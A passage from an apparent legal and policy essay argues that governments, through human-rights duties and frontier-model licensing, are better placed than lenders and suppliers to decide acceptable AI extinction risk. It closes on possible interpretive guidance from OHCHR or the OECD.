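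### Is this a job for governments?

Elected governments have a much better claim than a loan officer to decide what risk of extinction humanity should run, because a loan officer has no mandate to make that decision.

Legal scholars who apply human-rights law to this risk have also focused on the duties of governments. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of AI causing human extinction. They derive this obligation from the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against irreversible harm. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

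In March 2025, they found that existing rules did not address extinction. Even the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI risks, did not specifically cover it. California has since regulated some catastrophic risks through SB 53. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper mostly about rights for AI systems, also concludes that states would have to protect people from AI as individuals, as members of communities and "as a species".

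General Comment 36 gives this argument considerable support. States must adopt laws against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. They must also keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups and individuals, a duty directly relevant to a lab whose model can produce instructions for making a pathogen.

The argument has weaknesses too. The UN Human Rights Committee discussed autonomous weapons but not extinction by AI, and it recommended a precautionary approach to environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues extend that approach to AI by treating precaution as a general principle of international law, although they accept that its exact legal scope is still debated. A critic could add that slowing AI as a precaution might delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic. The committee also requires only reasonable measures that do not burden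 states disproportionately, so a government could claim that requiring labs to publish safety reports is enough.

States may also have duties to people abroad. In 2011 Ruggie wrote that international human-rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies did in other countries. By 2018 the committee held that a state must regulate activities on its territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people elsewhere. On that view, the United States would owe some protection to the Kenyan family in the earlier example. But the committee's general comments are not binding, and the US government has long denied that the treaty protects people outside American territory.

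Companies can't use a government's inaction as an excuse, because their responsibility under the UNGPs does not depend on whether states meet their own duties. They should also keep their lobbying consistent with their human-rights commitments, which an investor would fail to do if it advertised its careful due diligence while lobbying against mandatory safety tests.

A licensing system is one alternative to relying on financiers and suppliers. A lab would need a regulator's permission before it trained or released a frontier model.

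| | Government license | Due diligence by financiers and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | A regulator accountable to elected politicians | Each company for itself |
| Power over the lab | Can forbid training or release | Can withhold money, chips or computing power |
| Reach | Labs within the country's jurisdiction | Labs anywhere that need what the company provides |
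| When it can begin | After lawmakers pass a law | Immediately |
| Main weakness | Slow rules and pressure from industry | Less careful competitors |

Licensing would be a better way to decide what risk is acceptable, but due diligence would still be useful. A lender to a nuclear plant can check that the plant has a license and ask what the inspectors found, without deciding how safe a reactor must be. A lender to an AI lab could do the same, which would be much easier than judging biology tests. It should not treat the license as proof of safety, because the responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond obeying the law.

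### What can interpretation repair?

OHCHR has already issued interpretive advice on how the UNGPs apply to small shareholders and bank lending. OHCHR or the OECD could publish similar advice on catastrophic AI risk without waiting for a new treaty. The advice could confirm that a danger to everyone is a potential impact even if no victim can be identified, and that companies should rank only foreseeable dangers. It could also explain when experts or a public panel may stand in for the people at risk, and how far a model's benefits may influence the choice of safeguards.

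The same advice could establish that a small share of an enormous harm can be a substantial contribution. Banks would resist this most, because it could make them pay for remedy.

No interpretation can provide a remedy for extinction. At most, OHCHR or the OECD could tell companies to work harder to prevent harm that nobody could repair, which already follows from the definition of severity. They also cannot decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, or give eight billion people a say in that decision. A bank can insist that a lab run a test, but someone still has to decide what result is good enough. Governments should make that decision, preferably many of them together, because a model trained in one country could kill people in all the others.
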